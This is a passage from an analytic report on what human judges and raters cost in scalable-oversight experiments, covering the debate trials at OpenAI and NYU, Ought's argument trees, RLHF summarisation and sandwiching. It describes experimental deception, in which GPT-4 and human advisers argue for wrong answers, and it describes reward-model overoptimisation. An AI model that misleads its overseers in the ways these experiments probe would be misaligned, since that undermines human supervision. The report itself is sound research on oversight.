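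OpenAI did not publish the cost of its debate experiments. The only stated wage is in Barnes's August 2020 recruitment notice, *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, which offered trained honest debaters $30 an hour for, ideally, at least five hours a week over at least two months. At five hours a week, eight weeks' pay comes to $1,200 per person. If four to eight debaters worked five to ten hours a week for two to six months, their pay would total roughly $5,000 to $60,000. Five hundred verdicts of ten minutes each would add about $2,000. Researcher salaries were probably the largest cost. The 2019 work had four main researchers, and even half their time for six months would equal a full year of one researcher's salary.

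### Ought's trial with film reviews

Debate follows one line of argument, so it needs only three people. Barnes told Filan that a question broken into a tree of 30 parts would need 30 people, because each person may see only their own part. Ought (2020) tested a small version of this idea to find out whether people who each see one step of an argument can together judge whether its conclusion is true.

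An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be either true or false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and the subclaims with quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge then saw a single step, such as one subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. At least four people judged every step, and a claim passed only if all its steps passed.

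Ought collected 2,722 judgments on arguments about 51 reviews and analysed the 49 that had enough judgments. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With subclaims and quotations, the method classified 34 of the 49 claims correctly, or 69%. It accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true, but rejected 14 true ones.

Even this modest result is generous, because Ought chose the settings after seeing the data. One setting determined which judgment to use when people disagreed, and another determined how high that judgment had to be for a step to pass. Other reasonable choices gave 59% or 55%. The judges disagreed widely about the same steps and often failed to notice when evidence was missing. One film reviewer used "kids" and "brats" to describe activists who were immature adults, but no short quotation made this clear, so the words seemed to show that the activists were in high school.

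The methods and results sections don't report the total number of participants, their pay or their hours. If each judgment and its written explanation took two to ten minutes, all the judgments together took 90 to 450 hours and cost about $2,000 to $11,000 at the illustrative rate. If each of the two experts spent one to three hours per review at $30 an hour, their work added $3,000 to $9,000. The whole trial then plausibly cost $5,000 to $20,000, excluding the salaries of five researchers and the two people who built the software.

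Larger trees could have cost too much for a university group. Ought hoped eventually to show that accuracy improves with depth, and mentioned trees five levels deep. The trees in the trial had two levels and averaged 4.2 steps. If each claim still needed about three subclaims, a five-level tree would have around 150 steps, and 49 such trees would need some 55,000 judgments at the same number per step. Under the same assumptions about time, those judgments would cost between $44,000 and $220,000.

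But money alone would not have made the deeper trial worth running. If judges wrongly reject a sound step 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will accept every step of a true four-step claim about 81% of the time. With 150 steps, they will do so less than once in a thousand times. Ought needed more reliable judgments, or a rule for combining them that tolerated some errors, before collecting many more would be useful.

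### Why universities did not copy the work

Participant pay is probably the weakest of the three explanations, at least for debate and shallow trees. The estimates above are about the size of a modest research grant, and psychologists routinely pay participants. OpenAI had also given away the website and publicly asked social scientists for help.

The work of redesigning the rules explains the slow uptake better than the cost of paying judges does. It took researchers' time, which cheaper judges would hardly have reduced. It also suited a company team better than a doctoral student. Barnes and colleagues gave up comparisons with baselines because they could improve the rules faster without them, whereas a student usually needs such a comparison to publish.

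The inconclusive results probably mattered most. By the end of 2020 there was no accuracy figure for the physics debates that another group could try to reproduce or beat, and the latest rules had a flaw that their designers could not fix. Ought had published its data, but its headline figure varied by 14 percentage points depending on the settings. A newcomer would have had to start by designing a workable experiment. This is an inference from what the two organisations published, and a survey of academics who did not take up the work might show that many had never heard of it.

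University researchers later ran debates with human judges, starting with far simpler rules, as in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). For a subsequent study, the researchers hired half of New York University's debate team, according to a talk titled *Empirical Progress on Debate*.

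## Summarisation and sandwiching experiments at AI companies, 2020 to 2022

By 2020, OpenAI had language models that could write a passable summary of a short text, so people could judge an AI system's work instead of playing the part of the system, as they had in the debate games. Companies then ran experiments that trained models on human judgments, which took tens of thousands of judgments, and experiments that tested whether people answer questions better with a model's help. The second kind took about two thousand answers and probably cost about a twentieth as much.

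### Learning to summarise from comparisons

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit. People who write long posts there often add their own short summary, labelled "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), and the team had 123,169 posts with such summaries after filtering. Many of these summaries are poor, and a model trained to imitate them learns to imitate the poor ones too. The team wanted summaries that people would prefer, so they adapted the method that Christiano and colleagues had used for games and robots in 2017. Raters read a post and chose the better of two summaries. The team trained a reward model to predict these choices, then trained the summarising model against it. They repeated this in rounds, so that later comparisons included the improved models'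 summaries.

This training can go wrong, because the reward model has learned from certain kinds of summary and its scores for anything stranger are unreliable. The team therefore subtracted a penalty:

score = reward model's score − β × log(p_new / p_old)

Here p_old is the probability of the model writing this summary before the training, and p_new is the probability now. In the main experiments β was 0.05, so a summary that had become 100 times more likely lost about 0.23 points. When the team weakened the penalty too much, the reward model's scores kept rising but raters liked the summaries less. In extreme cases, raters preferred the summaries that scored lower.

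The method worked well with a suitable penalty. Raters preferred the summaries of a fairly small model, with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate the users, the figure was 43%. The team's best model had 6.7 billion parameters, and raters preferred its summaries about 65% of the time even after an adjustment for length.

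### Managing the raters

The team collected 64,832 comparisons. They trained their first reward model on about 10,800 of them and the last on the whole set. They reported that the work took "thousands of labeler hours" and significant researcher time.

The researchers spent much of their time on quality control. In an earlier project, raters had favoured summaries that the researchers considered poor. This time the researchers first made many comparisons themselves and wrote detailed instructions. They hired raters through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, and paid them to practise on a shared set of examples. They kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

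Before reading a post, raters wrote down what they thought each summary meant, because ambiguous phrases are easy to miss after reading the post. They then marked their preference on a nine-point scale. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's tasks came from a shared pool, so the researchers could see how often raters disagreed. The researchers also answered raters' questions in a chat room, held office hours and fired the weakest performers.

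On one subset of the comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other (73%), so much of the remaining disagreement was probably a matter of taste. Taking the majority view of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77% but would have tripled the cost, and the team usually paid for one judgment per pair.

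Some of the vetting may have been unnecessary. When the team left out the raters with the lowest agreement, the reward model did not improve. But those raters had all passed the initial selection, so this doesn't show that untrained crowdworkers would have been good enough.

### The labour bill

Stiennon and colleagues paid raters by the hour but did not publish the rate or the exact number of hours. A follow-up study, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), employed many of the same raters and recorded their speed, which helps in estimating the hours. Raters took about 2.5 minutes to read a passage from a book and another 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries of it. The Reddit posts in the earlier study were mostly a little shorter than these passages, but raters also had to write down interpretations, so four minutes per comparison is a reasonable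 central guess.

| Time per comparison | Total hours | Cost at $15 an hour | Cost at $20 an hour plus a 20% fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 2,161 | $32,000 | $52,000 |
| 4 minutes | 4,322 | $65,000 | $104,000 |
| 6 minutes | 6,483 | $97,000 | $156,000 |

The lower wage comes from Techzine's *OpenAI pays human contractors as little as $15 an hour*, an article about a later NBC News report. The average wage may have been even lower, since 30% of the raters who answered a question about nationality were Filipino. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) uses Google Cloud's rates to put the price of one human label at about $0.67. As a rough check, the whole set would cost $43,000 at that price.

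The computing was expensive too. Training the 6.7-billion-parameter model against the reward model took about 320 GPU-days, the equivalent of one graphics processor running for 320 days. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* also quotes an Amazon price of $32.77 an hour for a machine with eight processors, at which the training would cost about $31,000. That price is for newer chips, and the estimate leaves out failed runs and the original training of the language model. Labour was probably the larger expense for the final run, but it may not have been for the project as a whole.

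Christiano and colleagues had paid about $36 for the labour on one Atari game. Most of the increase came from reading, because a comparison took around four minutes instead of four seconds. The team also needed about twelve times as many comparisons. Harder tasks raise the price per comparison further. Contractors for *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI system that answers questions by searching the web, needed about ten minutes per comparison. At the illustrative rate, that is $4 each, excluding any payment for training the contractors.

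A university group could have run a much smaller version. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, so going from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000 gained only about 3.3 points. At four minutes each, the first 8,000 would have cost about $13,000. The team did not report how much worse the summaries would have been with only 8,000 comparisons.

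They also published all their comparisons. The sharing problem from the 2017 experiments was less severe because the team collected comparisons in large batches instead of continuously during training. From September 2020, another group could train a reward model on this task without hiring raters, and would need them only to check its final summaries. A thousand such checks at four minutes each would cost about $1,600.

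### A control that cost too much

The new models in the study were trained using thousands of hours of careful human work, while the models used for comparison imitated summaries that Reddit users had written quickly and for free. If the raters had spent those hours writing good summaries, a model that imitated them might have done just as well. Stiennon and colleagues wanted to test this important possibility but did not, calling it "prohibitively expensive". On the central estimate, the test would have cost another $65,000 to $104,000.

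This is unusually direct evidence that the cost of human feedback stopped an experiment, even at a company with far more money than a university group. But the main study went ahead without the control, which fits the weaker form of the cost explanation, in which expense affects how experiments are designed without preventing the research.

A year later, Wu and colleagues ran a version of the missing test on passages from books. A model that learned from 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one that imitated 10,000 written summaries. A model that learned from 10,000 of each clearly beat one that imitated 20,000 summaries. Comparisons were also more than three times as fast to collect as written summaries. Based on the recorded times, the labels for this test took about 2,600 hours of work, or $63,000 at $20 an hour plus the fee. The team used short passages instead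 of whole books to save human time.

Their main project was to summarise whole novels, which is a scalable oversight problem because raters needed more than 12 hours to read one. A program divided each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the book. Raters judged one step at a time, which took minutes. As in Ought's trial with film reviews, some errors came from missing context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand for a dance, and the model summarised this as a marriage proposal.

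Even when supervision is cheap, checking whether it worked can be expensive. Here, the team needed people who had read the books. Two raters read each of 40 recent books, including novels, wrote their own summaries and scored the model's. At 13 hours per reader for each book, that comes to 1,040 hours, or about $25,000. The best model's summaries scored five out of seven more than 15% of the time and six more than 5%, but on average they were much worse than the human ones.

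### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra regarded the Reddit study as a good start on a harder problem. The model's summaries were better than the original human-written ones, but raters could still tell a good summary from a bad one. Sandwiching was meant to go further by using supervisors who were worse at the task than the model, and only the experts could tell whether the supervisors had succeeded.

One of her examples uses short programming puzzles:

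1. Expert software engineers write solutions and give feedback, and researchers use both to train a coding model. Its performance sets the standard.
2. People who cannot program try to train a model to the same standard. They can have any help that does not come from the engineers. A model might explain technical terms or the reasons for its choices, and the researchers might split each puzzle into parts for different people.
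3. The researchers compare the two models.

The second step must not use the engineers' solutions or feedback. The experiment is practice for a future in which AI systems outperform every available expert, so a method that relies on experts would be useless then. Bowman and colleagues later specified that non-experts may not use even existing written material from the experts, who take part only at the end of each cycle. Cotra similarly wrote that the researchers' method should not depend on their own knowledge of the subject in a way that would fail in other subjects.

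The full design could easily cost more than the Reddit study, since it involves training a model twice, once with feedback from highly paid people. If engineers made 8,000 comparisons at ten minutes each for $60 an hour, their feedback alone would cost $80,000. The researchers would also have to repeat the training with non-experts whenever a way of helping them failed.

Such work involved dealing with contractors, and Cotra hoped it would lead to platforms that let researchers collect good human feedback "at the push of a button". These platforms would lower setup costs more than wages. Most of the work was happening in industry laboratories, but she encouraged professors whose laboratories could fine-tune openly available models, such as Google's T5, to consider starting a project right away.

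Paul Christiano led the Reddit study because he was worried about long-term risks from AI. Cotra thought it reasonably likely that, without him, nobody would have published a study of similar scale and quality for another year or so. If she was right, a shortage of people who wanted to do this work was holding it back even where there was money for raters.

### People and an unreliable assistant

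Bowman and colleagues ran the first experiment based explicitly on sandwiching, at Anthropic in 2022. Participants could talk to the model but not train it, and published answer keys replaced the experts. These two simplifications also removed the most expensive parts of the design.

The team used two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. QuALITY asks about stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes per question. Participants were therefore limited by their knowledge on MMLU and by time on QuALITY.

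The data-labelling company Surge AI recruited ten participants, five for each question set, and paid them at least $20 an hour. They answered 100 questions with the help of a chat assistant, then a different 100 without it. The assistant had 52 billion parameters and often made mistakes. Participants could ask it anything and restart the conversation if they suspected it was sticking to an earlier error.

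On MMLU, participants learned to trust the assistant's facts more than its arithmetic or its long chains of reasoning. Some asked for definitions before mentioning the question, or asked about each possible answer separately, restarting the conversation each time. On QuALITY, participants asked for quotations and searched the story to check that they were real.

| Who answered | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
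|---|---|---|
| One person alone, on average | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model, on average | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people alone, votes combined | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the assistant scored higher than either the assistant alone or people alone, most clearly on QuALITY. On MMLU, four unaided people who pooled their answers matched the model's best result, and the assistant raised their score from 66% to 78%. With 100 questions in each condition, that gain is only about twice its standard error (a measure of how much chance alone could move the result). Anthropic could have paid for more questions, but the team deliberately favoured careful work over quantity.

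The results also leave out one participant from each group, who scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY without help. Keeping them would have undermined the design, since participants were supposed to know less than the model, but removing them after the fact makes it harder to notice people whom the assistant does not help. As a second compromise, participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which strategies worked. Nobody supervising a system on questions with unknown answers would have that advantage. The feedback seems to have made little difference, as accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions.

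A more serious problem was overconfidence. On 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, the combined vote of the four assisted participants had the highest confidence the scoring allowed, and 19% of those answers were wrong. Participants sometimes accepted a false claim because it sounded plausible and they knew too little to check it.

The ten participants gave 2,000 answers in total. If QuALITY questions took 2.5 to 5 minutes on average, and the untimed MMLU questions took 5 to 15 minutes with the assistant and 1 to 3 without, the work would have taken about 90 to 230 hours. At $20 an hour plus a 20% fee, it would have cost roughly $2,200 to $5,600, excluding the pilots, the custom website and the researchers' salaries. A group that already had a suitable assistant could have doubled the number of questions for less than the price of a new graphics server.

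### Training an assistant or using an existing one

Testing whether help improves supervision is much more expensive if the researchers first have to train the helper. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) had done so at OpenAI a few months earlier, in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained models to point out flaws in summaries, then gave these critiques to human raters. Raters with the critiques found about 50% more flaws. The critiques also helped with summaries that people had deliberately written to mislead, which was a harder test than Anthropic's because nobody had designed Anthropic's assistant to deceive.

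To train the models, Saunders and colleagues collected over 6,000 questions with summaries, and tens of thousands of critiques, corrections and other pieces of human work. If each item took five minutes, every 10,000 would cost about $20,000 at the same rate. Bowman and colleagues instead suggested in their instructions that participants ask the assistant to criticise its own answers. Its critiques may well have been worse, but they required no new training data. Anthropic had already paid for the human feedback that made the assistant useful.

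Strong models could also make training cheaper. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) used only 100 pieces of written feedback on summaries. A model rewrote the summaries using the feedback, and the researchers trained a model on the best rewrites. People preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones 51% of the time (±5 points). Training on the original summaries gave 44%, so the feedback accounts for only part of the success. If each piece of feedback took ten minutes to write, all 100 would have cost about $400.

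Most university groups would have struggled to pay the wages for a full replication of the Reddit study, but they could have afforded those for Anthropic's test. For that test, they mainly needed access to a good enough chat assistant, which few of them could count on before the end of 2022.

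## Debate experiments at New York University, 2022 and 2023

A university group without a good chat assistant could still study debate by paying people to write the arguments. Researchers at New York University (NYU) did this three times in 2022 and 2023. In the two 2022 studies, judges read short arguments that freelancers had written in advance, and the arguments did not help. In the 2023 study, student debaters argued live in front of a judge who could question them, and judges did better with two debaters than with a single adviser. Because the group tried both a cheap design and a demanding one, its work is probably the best test of whether the price of human judgment kept universities from studying scalable oversight.

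### One argument for each answer

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested close to the simplest possible version of debate. They took questions from QuALITY, a set about long stories that Anthropic also used in its sandwiching experiment, and kept only the correct answer and the most tempting wrong answer to each. One writer read the story and argued for one answer in up to 500 characters, with one to three short quotations as evidence. Another writer argued for the other answer, and neither responded to the other's argument.

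The judges could open the whole story, but they had only 90 seconds to look at everything and then another 30 seconds to settle on an answer. Three judges answered each question in each of three conditions. On about half the questions, those whose wrong answer had passed both of the team's tests for being tempting, they did as follows:

| What judges could see | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Story only | 68.0% |
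| Story and quotations | 73.3% |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 71.7% |

The pattern was similar on the other questions. Quotations helped because they pointed judges to the relevant part of the story, and the arguments gave no further help.

Lack of time probably wasn't the main problem. In pilots, judges who had 120 seconds did hardly better with the arguments than judges who had 60, and most judges in the main study submitted their answers before the timer ran out. Mistrust may have contributed. Of the 91 judges who completed a survey afterwards, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, some after finding them misleading. Judges also slightly favoured longer arguments, although these were no more likely to be correct.

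The study was large enough for its null result to be informative. The published data cover 1,472 questions, with about 4,400 judgments in each condition. If those judgments were independent, the margin of error on the difference between two conditions was about two percentage points. Arguments of this kind could have had a tiny benefit, but a benefit of five points would almost certainly have shown up.

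### What a crowdworker's verdict cost

The 194 judges worked through Mechanical Turk. They earned $0.15 for each question and another $0.40 if they got it right, a split that was meant to discourage guessing. A judge who is right 65% of the time therefore earns, on average,

$0.15 + 0.65 × $0.40 = $0.41

per judgment, or $16.40 an hour at 90 seconds each. With 1,472 questions, three conditions and three judges in each, there were 13,248 judgments, which cost about $5,400 before fees.

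That cost estimate is low because the appendices list several other payments. Four hundred people took a paid reading test to become judges, and 249 passed. About one task in ten was a catch trial, which checks whether workers are paying attention by asking a question with an obvious answer. A separate group of pilot judges, who had to pass harder tests, rated the arguments while the writers were still working, so the team could give the writers feedback and bonuses.

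The writers were freelancers from Upwork. The team paid 24 applicants $36 each for a trial and hired the best 14. They earned $18 for each story plus bonuses averaging $7.43, or about $21 an hour after Upwork's fees. The bonuses depended on judges' choices, and a writer earned five times as much for persuading a judge of a wrong answer as of a right one.

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Main judges | $5,400 |
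| Catch trials | $750 |
| Qualifying tests for judges | $2,150 |
| Pilot judges | $3,000–9,050 |
| Platform fee of 20% on the items above | $2,250–3,500 |
| Writers, including the paid trial | $6,550 |
| Total | about $20,000–27,000 |

The range for pilot judges depends on whether they saw each question in one condition or in all three. The total is probably too low because it counts only the 112 stories in the published dataset. The team also collected arguments about stories from QuALITY's private test set, which it could not release. If all 14 writers had taken the maximum of 26 stories, their pay for the main task would have been about $9,300 instead of $5,700.

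The main verdicts cost $5,400, at most about a quarter of the total. Most of the rest went to producing the arguments and finding people who would take the task seriously. Each additional verdict then cost 41 cents plus the fee, because any number of judges can read the same pair of arguments.

### Counter-arguments and more careful judges

Parrish and colleagues suspected that debate might need each side to point out flaws in the other's case. In October 2022 most of the same team tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They hired new writers (10 according to the main text, 12 according to an appendix) to attack the existing arguments, again for about $20 an hour.

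They also chose the judges much more carefully. They hired 32 of 144 applicants on Upwork, partly based on a short persuasive story about the applicant's favourite fruit, then kept the 16 who did best in a pilot. These judges had five minutes for each judgment instead of 90 seconds, and gave one verdict after the opening arguments and another after the counter-arguments.

Judges could also abstain by leaving a seven-point slider in the middle instead of moving it towards one answer. At first, a confident correct answer earned a bonus of $0.60, a confident wrong one lost $0.60 and abstaining earned $0.15, so judges earned more on average by abstaining unless they were at least 60% sure. The judges were overconfident, and several disliked looking indecisive. The team then changed the payments to raise that threshold to 75%.

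The results below come from the final verdicts. The remaining judgments were abstentions.

| Bonus scheme | Result | Quotations only | Quotations, arguments and counter-arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain below 60% | Correct | 74.8% | 72.2% |
| Abstain below 60% | Wrong | 17.5% | 20.7% |
| Abstain below 75% | Correct | 66.7% | 64.7% |
| Abstain below 75% | Wrong | 13.7% | 13.3% |

None of the differences between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant. Bad writing doesn't seem to explain this. When members of the team read the arguments and counter-arguments for four stories, they rated every type above seven out of ten on average, and found that at least 85% of the counter-arguments responded to the argument they were supposed to attack. Ambiguity in some of the questions is a better explanation. A question about a story's mood, for example, can have two defensible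 answers, which makes it hard to say what a judge should learn from a debate.

As with OpenAI's physics debates, the researchers had bought better judging and were left with a problem in the design.

### Live debates with student debaters

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, kept the QuALITY questions but changed nearly everything else. The judge could no longer open the story and saw only the passages that the debaters chose to quote. A session went like this:

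1. The judge reads the question and the two answers, and says how likely each is to be correct.
2. The two debaters, who have access to the whole story, write their opening statements at the same time. Each has up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 can be quotations that the website has checked against the text.
3. The judge gives new probabilities and can ask questions or demand evidence. The debaters then reply in turn.
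4. The third step repeats until the judge decides to stop.

In consultancy, the lone adviser could write twice as much per turn, so that judges got the same amount of text per round as in a debate.

The website scored judges with the formula

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability that the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who gives up at once and says 50% scores −1. One who continues twice and ends up 90% sure of the correct answer scores about −0.25, but one who ends up 90% sure of the wrong answer scores about −3.4. Judges therefore had a strong reason to admit doubt, and a mild one not to prolong a debate that was going nowhere. The scores only affected a leaderboard, as participants received an hourly wage. In a talk, Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, described the incentives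 as "cookies and praise".

The 19 participants were 12 undergraduates from NYU's debate team, six members of the research team and a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal reasoning. They took turns as debaters and judges. The researchers also ran sessions in which OpenAI's GPT-4 argued, always with a human judge.

| Who argued | Sessions | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two people (debate) | 154 | 84% |
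| One person (consultancy) | 96 | 74% |
| GPT-4 on both sides (debate) | 87 | 78% |
| GPT-4 alone (consultancy) | 76 | 80% |

With human debaters, debate beat consultancy by ten points (p = 0.04). Debates were 68% as long as consultancies.

Debate had no such advantage with GPT-4, apparently because a single GPT-4 adviser lied too poorly for a second debater to help much. Dishonest human advisers fooled the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for dishonest GPT-4 advisers. Judges did worse when GPT-4 was arguing for the correct answer. The team therefore could not have saved money in 2023 by replacing the students with the model to study this question.

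Michael and colleagues estimated that judges could score at most about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had faulty answers. When they classified judges' mistakes in human debates, they found that the honest debater had failed to use the evidence well in 46% of them and that the judge had stopped after a single round in 25%. These findings are useful hints about what to improve, but they are based on only about 24 mistakes.

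### Why live debate might have worked better

Michael and colleagues suggested three differences that might explain why their study succeeded where the earlier ones had failed. Their debaters always had to allow for another round, so an opponent was more likely to answer a false claim. Their judges could ask about whatever confused them. They also knew less to begin with, since they could not skim the story and had to rely on what the debaters told them.

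All of these are plausible, but the experiments cannot show which ones mattered. The team changed them all at once, and also used experienced debaters who practised for months and discussed their mistakes in feedback sessions.

The experiments also made different comparisons. Those in 2022 tested whether arguments helped judges who already had the story and some useful quotations, while the 2023 study tested whether two debaters were better than one adviser. Without help, a judge in the 2023 study could only guess and would have been right about half the time, so almost any relevant quotation would have been an improvement. Nobody tested whether the short written arguments of 2022 would have helped judges more when they covered both sides than when they covered only one. They might have, in which case the three studies' results conflict less than their titles suggest.

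The features that may have made debate work are also the expensive ones, which complicates the cost explanation. A hundred judges can read the same pair of written arguments, but a live debate depends on one judge's questions, so each new verdict requires two debaters to debate again. Crowdworkers' judgments were cheap partly because the workers had no contact with the debaters. Parrish and colleagues called their design an initial step and did not say that they had chosen it to save money. But a group that chose it for that reason would have learned little about live debate, however many judgments it bought.

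### Nearly a year for 413 sessions

Michael and colleagues ran pilots in the autumn of 2022 and collected the data from February to August 2023. They noted that it took "nearly a full year" to get from the first pilots to the final results, which they blamed on the complexity of the design, the engineering and the logistics.

The logistics were awkward because the judges could not know the stories beforehand. Nobody could judge two questions about the same story, since the first debate would have given away part of the plot. The group couldn't discuss what had gone wrong in a debate until everyone had finished with that story. Participants could log in and take their turns at any time, but the team also had to set aside hours each week for debaters to be online together. Students joined and left between the spring and the summer.

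Michael and colleagues developed consultancy only in June and added GPT-4 to the website in July, so the four conditions involved somewhat different people with different amounts of practice. When they adjusted for who was judging, the p-value for the main comparison was 0.049, just below the usual significance threshold of 0.05. They attributed the uneven schedule to limits on engineering, people's availability and their own foresight.

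The wages were probably ordinary. Bowman said that the students came in for several hours a week over several months. If all 13 students worked three to six hours a week for 12 to 26 weeks at $20 an hour, they earned between $9,000 and $41,000 in total. An estimate based on the number of sessions gives 663 hours, or about $13,000 at the same wage, assuming two paid hours for each session with human debaters or advisers and one for each session with GPT-4.

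So the students' wages were roughly in the same range as the bill for the single-turn study, which had produced about 32 times as many verdicts. The later study differed in how much of the researchers' own time it took. If its three lead authors each spent half of that year on it, they worked a combined 18 months, and cheaper judges would have saved very little of that time.

More funding could have saved some of that time, for example by paying a software engineer to build the website. In that sense, part of the delay was a funding problem, though not one caused by the price of human feedback. The rest was a career problem, because a doctoral student who had seen two null results on the same questions would have needed some courage to spend a year of a three-year project on another attempt.

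### The price of a precise answer

The case for the cost explanation gets stronger when one asks how many sessions a convincing result requires. For a comparison of two success rates, p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for the number of sessions needed in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%. The 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the assumed size if it exists. For the NYU result of 84% against 74%, this gives

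n = 7.84 × (0.1344 + 0.1924) / 0.01 ≈ 256

sessions per condition. If the true rates were 79% and 74%, the answer would be about 1,120. The gap appears squared in the denominator, so an effect half as large needs roughly four times as many sessions.

Michael and colleagues had 154 debates and 96 consultancies, so a true gap of ten points would have produced a significant result only about half the time. The 95% confidence interval around the gap they found runs from roughly zero to 21 points, so the benefit of the second debater could be anywhere from negligible to very large. Small studies that reach significance also tend to exaggerate the effect, because the ones that happen to underestimate it don't reach significance.

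The table compares the price of live sessions, which take two paid hours and cost $40 each, with the price of having crowdworkers judge existing arguments. The time estimates are based on the 2023 team's average of 59 sessions a month.

| Accuracies to tell apart | Sessions in total | Live sessions | Time at the 2023 pace | Crowdworkers' verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84% and 74% | 512 | $20,000 | 9 months | $210 |
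| 79% and 74% | 2,240 | $90,000 | 38 months | $920 |

A bigger team could work faster, but it would have to recruit and train more debaters. It would also need many stories. With 19 judges, each would have to judge about 118 sessions in the larger experiment, all on different stories, and the single-turn dataset contains only 112 stories.

A university group could therefore afford to test whether live debate gives a large benefit. It would have struggled to measure a small benefit, or to compare half a dozen sets of rules whose effects differ by a few points. Improving a protocol consists mostly of such comparisons, so in this case the cost of human feedback limits later experiments more than the first.

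Human judging has since become cheaper for researchers who let language models write the arguments. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) collected 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions with human judges, and the debate tasks took about 11 minutes each. To find judges, the researchers surveyed 650 people about their background and views on COVID-19, and 68 qualified. They listed $1,480 in payments and $493 in platform fees under participant selection. The fees were a third of the payments, so the 20% used in the estimates above may be too low.

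More precise results still cost more money. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) studied whether rhetorical tricks can sway human judges. The researchers, at Brown University, had language models write 68 debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of these, one side used a trick such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The researchers recruited 400 people through Prolific, a platform for research participants, and paid each of them $4.50 for about 15 minutes, plus $0.50 for naming the real culprit. The payments came to at most $2,000 before fees.

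Across all the tricks, judgments shifted by 8.6 points towards the side that used one, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points. The team had kept only tricks that swayed at least one language model, so ordinary rhetoric may well have a smaller effect. The estimated shifts for the four individual tricks were between 7.1 and 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant. Based on the published margin of error for anchoring (making an early claim that affects how people interpret later evidence), the study would have needed about three times as many participants for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the size it found. That would have cost about $6,000 before fees, which is hardly prohibitive.

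### Outside money and the link to Anthropic

The NYU group did not rely on a technology company to employ its raters. For the single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues thanked Eric and Wendy Schmidt, Samsung Research, Apple and the US National Science Foundation. Michael and colleagues also thanked the Schmidts and the National Science Foundation, along with Open Philanthropy, and OpenAI gave them access to GPT-4 and credits for using it. Both papers list the same two National Science Foundation grants, so at least some of the money came from the public funding that American academics ordinarily apply for.

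Bowman also listed the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports university research on such risks, among the funders of the NYU work. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $40,000 over three years to the initiative for a project led by Bowman on a dataset and methods for aligning language models. The grant is about equal to the highest estimate above for the students' wages and is small by the standards of machine-learning research, but to get one, a group has to know that such funders exist and be able to interest them.

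The NYU group is an imperfect example of academics working on their own, because Samuel Bowman, the senior author of all three studies, also worked at Anthropic. From 2022 he was on leave from the university and spent most of his time leading a research group at Anthropic, while continuing to advise research at NYU. The 2023 paper lists both of his affiliations. Anthropic's own debate research drew on the same plans, which *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes as an agenda developed at NYU and Anthropic.

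Bowman's position probably mattered more for the group's knowledge and access to advice than for models or funding. None of the three studies used Anthropic's models as debaters, and the company is not listed among the funders. The 2023 paper's acknowledgements include Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes, who had worked on debate at OpenAI. Most professors who might have wanted to try such an experiment could not have consulted them so easily.

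The group did not go on to run a larger version with people. Its next debate study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), used language models as both debaters and judges. Julian Michael, the first author of the 2023 study, said in his 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that making debate competitive might take far more human effort and computing, and so might suit well-resourced places best. He was talking about training AI systems through debate, which is a much bigger undertaking than testing whether debate helps a judge.

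The NYU researchers also benefited from QuALITY, which Bowman's group had already built. Each debate experiment could start with its hard questions and reliable answers, and the costs above do not include the money spent earlier to produce them.

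## Question sets built for oversight research

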